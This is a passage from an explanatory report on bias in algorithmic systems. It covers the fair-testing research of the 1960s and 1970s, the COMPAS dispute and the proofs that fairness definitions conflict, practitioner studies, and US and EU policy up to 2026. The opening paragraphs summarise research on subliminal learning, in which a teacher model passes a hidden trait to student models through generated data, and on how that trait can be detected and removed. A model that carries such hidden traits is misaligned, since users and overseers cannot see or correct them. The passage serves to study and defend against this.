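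Knowing which teacher model produced the data helps only if somebody knows what is wrong with that teacher. Egan and colleagues designed a method for cases where nobody knows. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, then train a separate copy of the same starting model on each. The copies learn different skills, but a hidden trait should change them all in much the same way. The researchers look for the most consistent change and exaggerate it until the model starts mentioning, for example, its favorite animal in answers about something else. They can then subtract that change. This worked for animal preferences with almost no loss of skill, but the method can miss a trait that passes through only some of the tasks.

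A developer can also train a control student on data from a neutral teacher and compare the two students, as in most of these experiments. The comparison has to use the training method and opening instruction planned for the real product, because the same lists of numbers produced a cat preference of 3% in one student and 87% in another. It should also cover related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can move more towards a similar color than towards the teacher's favorite.

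## How fairness research began, faded and returned

Most of the bias studies described so far date from after 2010, but much of their mathematics is older. In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers working on school and job tests defined fairness between groups, found that some of their definitions conflict, and then largely gave up the subject.

### Fair tests, 1966–1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers and by institutions that receive federal money. People soon asked whether the tests that employers and universities used were discriminatory. A test resembles a simple model. Its questions are the features, its score is usually a weighted sum of the answers, and the label is the later outcome it should predict, such as college grades. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced the research that followed and matched its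 definitions of fairness to those in machine learning.

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service fitted a single line to predict all students' college grades from their test scores. She called the test biased for a group if the line's predictions for that group were consistently too high or too low. She compared SAT scores with the grades of Black and white students at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may have been more biased than the test, in which case Cleary's method would be misleading.

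Robert Guion, who studied employment, wrote in 1966 that people who are equally likely to succeed in a job should be equally likely to get it. He recognized that nobody can observe how likely a person is to succeed. An employer learns only whether the people it hired succeeded.

In the 1970s, researchers shifted their attention from the test to how institutions used it, and so to who scored above the cut-off. Thorndike, Nancy Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick each described a quantity that could be equal across groups, though not all of them recommended making it equal.

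| Described by | What is equal across groups | Name in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thorndike (1971) | number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed | none in common use |
| Cole (1973) | share of those who would succeed who are selected | equality of opportunity |
| Linn (1973) | share of those selected who succeed | predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Cole's share, and the share of those who would fail who are rejected | equalized odds |

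### The first proof of a conflict

In 1971 Darlington showed that definitions of this kind can contradict each other. He rewrote each one as a rule for the correlation between test scores and group membership. Suppose that group membership correlates at 0.2 with later success, test scores correlate at 0.5 with success, and all three quantities follow normal distributions. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation between group and score of 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5), while Thorndike's requires 0.2. Another definition, under which group should make no difference to the scores of equally successful people, requires 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), and a definition based on equal average scores requires 0.

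A test has only one correlation with group membership, so here it can satisfy only one of the four definitions. Cleary's definition, Thorndike's and the one about equally successful people agree only if the test predicts success perfectly, or if success is unrelated to group. A weak test may be unable to meet Cleary's definition at all. If the test correlated at only 0.1 with success, the definition would require a correlation of 2 between test scores and group membership, but correlations cannot exceed 1.

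### Why the research stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions seems to have stopped immediately after. No definition had won general agreement, and several researchers had concluded that they could not choose one on statistical grounds. Linn wrote that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers had to deal with them openly. Petersen and Novick wanted institutions to directly weigh the social value of reducing disadvantage, because they thought institutions that equalized a statistic could end up endorsing the discrimination they meant to correct. In 2001 Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

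A narrower method survived. Since 1979, test makers have looked for individual questions that equally able people from different groups answer correctly at different rates. But they usually measure ability by the score on the same test, so they can miss a bias that affects every question.

Some of the ideas also reached employers. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice called race-norming. Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

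Fairness research had largely disappeared by the end of the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen was adjusting his admissions program to match the selectors' decisions at St George's. He could have learned from that research what to check.

### Bias in computer systems

Researchers who studied the ethics of computing came to the subject separately. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined bias in a computer system as discrimination that is systematic and unfair. This definition excludes systematic errors that don't lead to unfair outcomes, as well as isolated unfair outcomes.

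They sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people behind a system, as at St George's. Technical bias comes from the engineering, such as a cut-off that turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, often because circumstances differ from those its designers had in mind. The pneumonia model would have shown emergent bias if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home.

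### Discrimination in data mining

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini restarted the technical work in Italy with *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). They studied the if-then rules that software extracts from records of past decisions, such as credit decisions. They showed that a rule can discriminate without mentioning a protected group, because someone can combine it with background knowledge.

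For example, a bank's records might show that it refuses 75% of applicants from one district, compared with 25% overall. Census data might then suggest that 80 of every 100 applicants from the district belong to an ethnic minority. At most 20 of the 75 refusals could have gone to other applicants, so the bank would have refused at least 55 of the 80 minority applicants, or 69%. The same three researchers developed automatic procedures for finding such cases in *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010).

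Dwork and colleagues, whose objection to deleting protected attributes came up earlier, also proposed a definition of fairness that compares individuals instead of groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, M gives each person's probabilities of the possible outcomes, and D measures how different those probabilities are. In short, a model should treat similar people similarly.

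In the hiring example, a qualified club member scored 0.77 and a qualified non-member 0.53, a difference of 0.24. If club membership has no bearing on the job, the two applicants are alike and d is 0, so the model violates the rule even though it passed the test of fairness through unawareness. To satisfy the rule, the model must give all qualified applicants the same score, which closes the gap between the groups.

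It fails only if somebody has decided that club membership should not count. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) calls choosing d, the measure of similarity, the major stumbling block, because it seems to require solving a hard problem of fairness first. Guion faced the same difficulty in 1966. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe his definition as a special case of Dwork's, with the probability of success as the measure of similarity.

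### The first workshop

In December 2014, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop's abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents it as a response to a White House report from that year, which had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody intended it.

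Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician on the closing panel, described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She had left her job in 2011 to study these questions and believed that nobody else was working on them. By then the Italian group had been publishing on discrimination for three years, so the people interested in the subject did not yet know of one another.

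One talk described an experiment with simulated browser users who differed only in their stated sex. Google showed the simulated men far more ads for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000, though the researchers could not tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. In another talk, Sorelle Friedler proposed replacing each person's score with their rank within their own group. O'Neil approved of the idea and called it essentially affirmative action. Race-norming, which American employers had been forbidden to use on test scores for 23 years, relies on the same calculation.

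*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst, explained how data mining can discriminate through the choice of label, flawed examples, the selection of features, and proxies. Under US law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if it can show that the practice predicts job success. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so Barocas and Selbst expected the law to miss much of the harm.

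### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica drew wide attention to algorithmic bias with an investigation of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that Northpointe, the software's maker, derived the scores from 137 questions and did not disclose the calculation.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to court and jail records and counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offense within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions of reoffending.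 These percentages follow from their counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had flagged | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision: share of those flagged who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

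ProPublica emphasized the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not to have been flagged as higher risk, and white reoffenders were far more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing in both groups. About six in ten flagged defendants reoffended, whether Black or white. Other critics found that this also held for each score from 1 to 10, a property called calibration. ProPublica answered that the company was taking the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants the software had misclassified.

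Both sides' numbers were correct. ProPublica wanted the equality that Petersen and Novick had described in 1976, and Northpointe was defending the one Linn had described in 1973.

Northpointe's argument worked less well for sex than for race. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. By the company's own standard, a high-risk rating did not mean the same thing for men and women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

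### The formula

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that cannot generally go together. For any group and any cut-off,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. This is just bookkeeping. The base rate and miss rate determine how many reoffenders the tool flags, the precision determines how many other people it flags along with them, and dividing by the number who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

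The formula matches the table for both groups of defendants in Broward County, giving 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

To see the effect of the base rate alone, suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, one with a base rate of 51% and the other with a base rate of 39%.

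| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Others flagged | 204 | 156 |
| People who did not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 41.6% | 25.6% |

The 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 25.6% at the same precision, the tool would have to miss 63% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group. If the precision is the same and the base rates differ, either the false positive rates or the miss rates must differ too.

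Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but raising it did not remove the disparity. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, s₁, in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score, s₀. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the base rate:

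p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p

which rearranges to

s₀ / (1 − s₁) = p / (1 − p)

If s₀ and s₁ are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is a tool that gives every reoffender 1 and everyone else 0, because then the left side is 0/0. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the two exceptions Darlington found 45 years earlier. COMPAS was far from perfect, ranking a pair of defendants in the right order only about 64% of the time.

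### What the proofs left open

The proofs establish that some difference in error rates is unavoidable when base rates differ, but not that it has to be as large as the one in Broward County. If white defendants had the same base rate as Black defendants, and their precision and miss rate were unchanged, the formula would give them a false positive rate of 38%, still below the actual 45% for Black defendants.

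The proofs also leave open which equality to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly made no recommendation, and noted that the conflict arises for human decision-makers too. Chouldechova argued that the choice depends on how the rating is used. If a low rating meant release and any higher rating meant ten days in jail, then with the Broward error rates, Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend would spend an average of 4.5 days in jail, compared with 2.3 for white defendants who did not. If a higher rating brought extra support instead, as a score used by the federal probation system is meant to, the same error rates would benefit Black defendants more.

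Both sides also used arrest as the label for reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people who offend than white people who offend, part of the difference in base rates is measurement bias, and some of the white defendants counted as false positives had committed new crimes without being arrested.

The data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year file, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changes the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend, but it inflates the precision. By Chouldechova's formula, only about 52% of flagged defendants reoffended, not 61%.

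### A field of its own

Chouldechova and Roth wrote in October 2018 that fairness had grown within two years from a niche topic with "a trickle of papers" a year into a major subfield of machine learning. Narayanan's *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (2017) already contained enough material on fairness for a university course.

The first conference dedicated to fairness research, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, took place at New York University in February 2018. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees from computer science, law and the social sciences. Its proceedings, published by PMLR, include *Gender Shades*, the audit of commercial face analysis.

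Publication counts vary with what they include, but they show research increasing at around the same time. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023) found 97 studies that uncovered discrimination by algorithms, the earliest from 2009, with a sharp rise in 2018. In *Software Fairness* (2022), 93% of the papers surveyed dated from 2017 or later.

*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI. The yearly number grew slowly from 2015, reaching 53 in 2021, then jumped to 145 in 2023. It has barely risen since, with 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Machine learning research as a whole was also growing, so these numbers do not show that fairness took up a larger share of it.

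Public scandals influenced what researchers studied. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) reviewed 1,570 papers and found more work on criminal risk scores after ProPublica's investigation, and more on employment after news about Amazon's recruiting tool. Even so, only 28% of the papers from 2023 focused on a specific area such as health or hiring, up from 12% in 2016.

Fairness researchers came from few places. Shrestha and colleagues found that 49% of papers had a first author from the United States. The share was 58% for papers on general definitions and methods, which people in other countries then apply to their own problems.

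### Treating the data as given

Much of the new work took a finished dataset and adjusted the model or its predictions until some measure of fairness improved. The dataset was often ProPublica's COMPAS data, which reporters had assembled for one investigation and which became a benchmark. Lenders and Oloo note that many papers tested a new method on this data without otherwise considering criminal justice.

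In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 others who worked with machine learning. They observed that research had mostly treated training data as fixed, while most of the interviewees' teams considered data collection the most important place to act. About a fifth of survey respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. The most common remedy was collecting more training data, which 73% of those teams had tried.

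Few teams had a method for collecting the data they were missing. A software engineer described data collection as "almost like the wild west". An engineer on an essay-scoring product needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, but did not know how to find them without paying people to score everything. Later, the models that graded English learners' science answers had the same shortage. Customers told an image-captioning team that its product misidentified celebrities from some countries, but nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like, so they could not choose which pictures to add.

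Many teams also could not measure the problem because they did not know their users' race or sex. One group working on automated hiring built a tool to guess both from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it.

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and by approaching teams that had received bad press, so the teams in the study probably cared more about fairness than most. Collecting more data does not help when the labels are wrong.

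### Documenting datasets

Holstein's interviewees also wanted better communication between the people who collect data and the people who train models on it. Of the survey respondents who answered a question about tools for this, 52% thought such tools would be very or extremely useful.

Timnit Gebru and six colleagues, three of whom also worked on Holstein's study, proposed a way to provide that information in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part that lists its properties and the conditions it can withstand. Gebru and her colleagues wanted every dataset to come with a similar document, in which its creators answer standard questions about why they made it, who and what it covers, how they collected, cleaned and labeled the examples, which uses it suits, and who maintains it.

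Answering a datasheet's questions can make a dataset's creators notice a gap while they can still fill it. Without those answers, outsiders have to reconstruct the dataset's history, as researchers did when they worked out what a blocklist had removed from the web collection C4. A datasheet for the COMPAS file would have told later users that the label recorded arrests and which defendants ProPublica had left out, but they would still have had no record of who had actually committed a crime.

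## Why the problem was slow to get attention

Machine learning researchers began studying fairness in large numbers only after 2016, but St George's had been using a computer to reject applicants since the early 1980s. The table gives three dates for each of eleven cases. Bias counts as recorded once someone reported it or raised it with colleagues, and as widely known once it appeared in national news, an official report or a widely read paper.

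| System or dataset | Introduced | Bias first recorded | Widely known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St George's admissions program | by 1982 | 1984 | 1988 |
| Pneumonia models (never used on patients) | mid-1990s | mid-1990s | 2015 |
| Commercial face matching | by 2002 | 2003 | 2018–19 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 2007 | 2014 | 2018 |
| word2vec | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 |
| COMPAS in Broward County | by 2013 | 2016 | 2016 |
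| Impact Pro | by 2013 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | 2014 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Google Photos | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 |
| GPT-3 and its successors (dialect) | 2020 | 2024 | 2024 |
| UK police face searches | by 2022 | 2022 | 2025 |

In seven of the eleven cases in the table, somebody had recorded the bias at least a year before it became widely known. The gap was about 15 years for face matching and about 20 for the pneumonia models. In the other four cases, the first people to record the bias were outsiders who made it public at once. The usual delay is probably longer than these dates suggest, because someone may have noticed the bias earlier without recording it, and the table can't include biased systems that nobody exposed.

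### Tests that missed it

Developers usually judged a model by its overall score on held-out examples, which can hide both a faulty label and errors on a rare group. Impact Pro's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so even a developer who had checked accuracy by race would have found little wrong. The asthma rule in the pneumonia models was also hard to detect this way because it improved their scores.

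Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues found in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021) that developers still relied on overall scores in 2020. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses, such as cancer diagnosis and wildlife protection, in India, the United States and four African countries. Of the developers, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a fault in the data causes problems later in a project. The developers had no direct measure of a dataset's quality, so they watched the whole system's accuracy. Models for eye disease worked on clean training images but failed when real images had small specks of dust. The slowest faults took two or three years to surface.

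But checking for bias was never technically hard. Calculating a score separately for each group requires only a record of who belongs to which group, and US government scientists did this for face matching in 2003. At St George's, Joe Collier only had to change two entries on one application. The usual test explains why developers didn't notice the problem by chance, but not why so few checked for it.

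### Faith in neutral calculation

A senior committee at St George's reviewed the admissions program and saw nothing wrong with it. PredPol said its software could eliminate concerns about profiling. Both fit a common belief that a calculation can't be prejudiced. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) describes milder versions of this belief among researchers, such as the idea that a model's social effects are outside their expertise, or that whoever supplied bad data is to blame for any fault.

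Hardly anyone seems to argue in print that machine learning is neutral, so it is hard to know how many people believed it and how many just found it a convenient excuse. Geoffrey Franglen, who wrote the St George's program, can't have thought it neutral, since he told Collier that it used to be worse. Faith in computers may explain why the committee looked no further, but the staff who knew what the program contained must have had other reasons for keeping quiet.

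### Rewards for models over data

Finding a gap in a dataset is slow work that brings little credit. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed said that models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and went unrewarded. Their courses had used small, clean datasets, but 74% of them had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared for it. One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data only after patrollers disputed the model's predictions. Following the model could have concentrated patrols in some areas and left others unprotected, much as drug arrest records concentrated police patrols in the Oakland simulation.

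These interviews were about data quality in general, not bias between groups, and they rely on people's accounts of their own projects. Birhane's team instead read the main sections of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of these papers, 96% presented performance as a merit and 77% novelty, but none mentioned justice. Two mentioned possible harms, and only one of those discussed them. Most (68%) mentioned no social need or effect.

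A paper on a faster training method has little reason to discuss justice, so the lack of such discussion is weak evidence that researchers avoided the subject. The study also can't show that a focus on performance earned the papers their citations, because it has no less-cited papers for comparison. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) leaves the link between values and citations to future work. Some of the 100 papers also date from 2018 and 2019, when fairness research was growing fast, so the field's rewards did not stop people from starting that research.

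Fairness researchers then picked up some of the same habits. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021 and documented 226 datasets. More than 100 of these appeared in only one paper, whereas the census table Adult appeared in 118, the COMPAS data in 81, and German Credit, a set of borrower records, in 35. Fabris and colleagues doubt that any of the three is a suitable general benchmark, because of their contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, coding mistakes and age.

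Researchers' incentives best explain why bias in Labeled Faces in the Wild and word2vec was slow to get attention. Anyone could download and inspect either one, but researchers earned credit for using them to get higher scores.

### Who worked on the systems

Jacky Alciné found the Google Photos error in his own pictures. If more of the app's testers had been Black, as he is, one of them might have found it before release. Of the 53 people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed, 45 were men, which the researchers attributed partly to their sampling and partly to the makeup of the AI industry.

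Other discoveries depended more on access or professional knowledge. Doctors could recognize the danger of the asthma rule without having asthma. William Evans discovered what the St George's program did because he operated it. In the interviews, 43% of practitioners described problems caused by AI developers having to interpret data from subjects they did not know well, such as biology or medicine. Teams often worked with specialists, but mostly to collect data or fix problems, and seldom throughout a project.

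A more varied workforce would probably have caught some errors sooner, particularly those that users can see, as in Google Photos. It would have helped less with Impact Pro, because a Black patient left out of the extra care program could not have known that a white patient with the same score was healthier.

### Missing records and secret systems

To compare how a system treats different groups, an outsider needs its results and a record of who belongs to which group. Britain's national application form did not ask about race when St George's was using its program. The team that exposed the bias in Impact Pro had access to a commercial model's inputs, which was unusual. The public learned about Amazon's tool because five people spoke to a reporter. Britain's data protection regulator heard about the bias in police face searches three years after the Home Office had found it in its own tests.

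Secrecy does not explain the delay in every case. The maker of COMPAS kept its formula secret, but ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and did not need the formula. Google released its word vectors publicly, yet two years passed before anyone described their gender bias, which a researcher could have tested for with a few words such as "he" and "she".

### Low stakes before wide use

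Before the 2010s, relatively few decisions about people relied on machine learning, so a biased model could look like a technical curiosity. The pneumonia models fit this explanation. No hospital used them, so the team could discard the neural network without having to warn anyone. The 1960s research on fair tests also fits, because it began when universities and employers were already using tests to select people, and a new law had just banned discrimination in admissions and hiring.

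But that research stopped after 1976, even though institutions kept using tests. The stakes were also high for applicants to St George's in 1982. And an institution that depends on a system may become less willing to correct the system's faults, as happened with the British police and their face searches.

It is hard to test this explanation against the growth of fairness research after 2016. Companies and governments were adopting more models, neural networks were improving quickly, and ProPublica's investigation made headlines, all within a few years. Any of these could have drawn researchers to the subject.

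### The same findings under other names

Specialists in educational testing showed in 1971 that definitions of fairness can conflict, 45 years before computer scientists proved something similar during the COMPAS dispute. The testing specialists wrote about "test bias" and "selection" in educational measurement journals, which machine learning researchers had little reason to read.

Knowledge can also fail to spread within a field. Fabris and colleagues distinguish between information that nobody has written down and information that exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Many fairness papers use German Credit to study bias by sex, even though a 2019 report pointed out that the borrowers' sex can't be reliably recovered from the data. In another case, researchers presented a face dataset as only the second with race labels when at least four already existed.

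Older work could not have exposed any particular system, though. ProPublica's reporters could have learned from the 1971 proof what kind of conflict to expect, but not how often COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County. Unfamiliar vocabulary was also not a problem for the 2003 face test, since its report was written for people who worked on face recognition and stated plainly that the systems did worse on women.

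Researchers also disagreed about which field the problem belonged to. In 2016 the writer Brian Christian began working full-time on *The Alignment Problem*, a book about getting machine learning systems to do what people want. He suspected that fairness research was part of the same project as AI safety, which was then mostly about dangers from more capable future systems. He recalls in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that about half the people he spoke to agreed and half disagreed. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, supported the idea early on and told him the two were closely related even at a technical level.

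The cases offer some support for Christian's hypothesis. Safety researchers worry about systems that optimize a stand-in for the real goal, as Impact Pro did with cost, and about models that fail when conditions differ from their training, as the X-ray networks did in new hospitals. By 2021 Christian believed more people had come to accept his hypothesis than had turned against it. But he was judging support for his own idea, and he chose whom to interview. Even if his estimate is right, it doesn't show that the disagreement delayed anyone's work on bias.

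### Knowing and not acting

Some organizations kept using biased systems even after they learned of the bias, so poor tests, secrecy and scattered findings can explain only part of the delay. In 1984 a manager at St George's told Evans to keep his concerns quiet, and the program ran for at least two more years. British police chiefs ordered a stricter face-search threshold after learning of the bias in 2024, then dropped it a month later because it produced fewer leads.

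Amazon, by contrast, found the bias in its models within about a year, edited them and eventually gave up the project. This protected its recruiters to some extent, but Amazon told no one outside the company, so others building similar tools did not learn what it had found until 2018.

Pressure from outsiders seems to have produced faster repairs. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ greatly reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within little more than a year of the *Gender Shades* test. Optum confirmed the bias in Impact Pro on its own data after the researchers contacted it, and worked with them on a better label. These companies could improve their products without giving up anything their customers valued. The police believed that a fairer threshold would give them fewer leads, and being told about the bias was not enough to make them adopt one.

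### Was the problem really neglected?

Some of this history supports a rival view that specialists never neglected the problem and only newcomers thought it was new. Psychologists published work on test fairness from 1966 to 1976. Friedman and Nissenbaum classified the biases of computer systems in 1996, the US government measured the accuracy of face matching separately for men and women in 2003, and Italian researchers began work on discrimination in data mining in 2008. In 2011, Cathy O'Neil was one of the newcomers who thought the problem was new.

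Specialists published relevant research for most of the period, as the rival view holds, but the people who built the systems were slow to use it. In 2014, 11 years after the government test reported accuracy by group, Facebook announced near-human accuracy in face matching without reporting results by group. Hundreds of papers on word vectors appeared before one described their sexism. Whether attention was slow also depends on which problem we mean. Researchers had long written about the conflict between definitions of fairness, but nobody could have studied bias in word2vec before 2013.

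### Whether the attention has lasted

The yearly number of papers on bias in AI jumped in 2023 and held steady through 2025, but much of that work depends on companies. In the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru in December 2020 made many researchers doubt that companies would tolerate criticism of their own products. Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and colleagues had written a paper about the risks of large language models, including the prejudices they absorb from web text. Managers asked her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

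Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later, for what it called violations of its code of conduct, the company also fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the history of fair testing. The disputed paper came out in 2021 and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. The number of papers on bias kept growing, so the dismissals did not stop research in general. They may have made people inside companies more cautious, but publication counts don't include studies that were never started.

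### US policy since 2025

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. Disparate impact arises when a practice looks neutral but harms one group more than others without a good enough justification. A model can easily have a disparate impact that nobody intended, as Impact Pro did.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights regulations that December, and the Transportation Department announced its repeal in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department said it would now treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the harm is intentional (Ma, *Education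 Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department followed with a final rule, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines its effects on racial disparities in care.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave up disparate impact claims on 7 August, after similar steps by the Justice Department and the federal housing and consumer finance agencies, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* justifies the decision by arguing that differences between groups can have innocent causes and that almost any practice affects groups differently. The FTC also argues that companies can protect themselves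 from these claims only by balancing their results by race, which it considers discrimination. In its view, investigators can still prove intent behind a policy that looks neutral. It also objects that when race hasn't been recorded, investigators guess it from surnames and addresses. The St George's program made a similar guess from surnames and birthplaces.

The commission is right that a gap alone doesn't prove unfairness. In the COMPAS dispute, some difference in error rates was unavoidable because the base rates differed. But the remaining test, intent, would miss most of the ways models absorb bias from data. Lawyers also disagree about how strict the old rules were. The commission says the business necessity defense gives companies little protection in practice, while Barocas and Selbst expected a similar defense to excuse much of the harm from data mining. Burrows (2026) used to chair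 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she argues that it is sensible to judge any screening tool, as the law does, by whether it measures what the job requires.

Disparate impact remains part of the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can repeal, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) points out. Workers can still sue, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case have done, but they may have less federal guidance and data to rely on. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a plan to withdraw guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination. These guidelines date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. The agency projected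 a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Another of its proposals would end the most comprehensive federal source of data on the makeup of American workforces, according to the law firm Seyfarth. That would make disparities harder to detect, just as they were in Britain when the application form didn't ask about race.

The federal government has also opposed some attempts to correct bias in AI. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts them. The FTC (2026) proposed that a company may be deceiving users if it steers its system's outputs towards ideological goals without telling them. It cited Colorado's AI law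 as one that seems to force companies to alter outputs. Colorado has since revised that law (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*, 2026).

*The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an article by the campaign group Free Press, describes the FTC's proposal as pressure on companies not to fix algorithmic bias. On its face, the proposal covers only changes that companies hide. It might have covered OpenAI's secret additions to DALL-E 2 prompts, but it might not cover a correction that a company announces. Deciding what counts as a truthful output is harder. A model that describes women in an occupation as younger than the men reflects its training text, but the census shows no such pattern, so correcting the model would make it more accurate.

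### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the amendment's final approval on 29 June.

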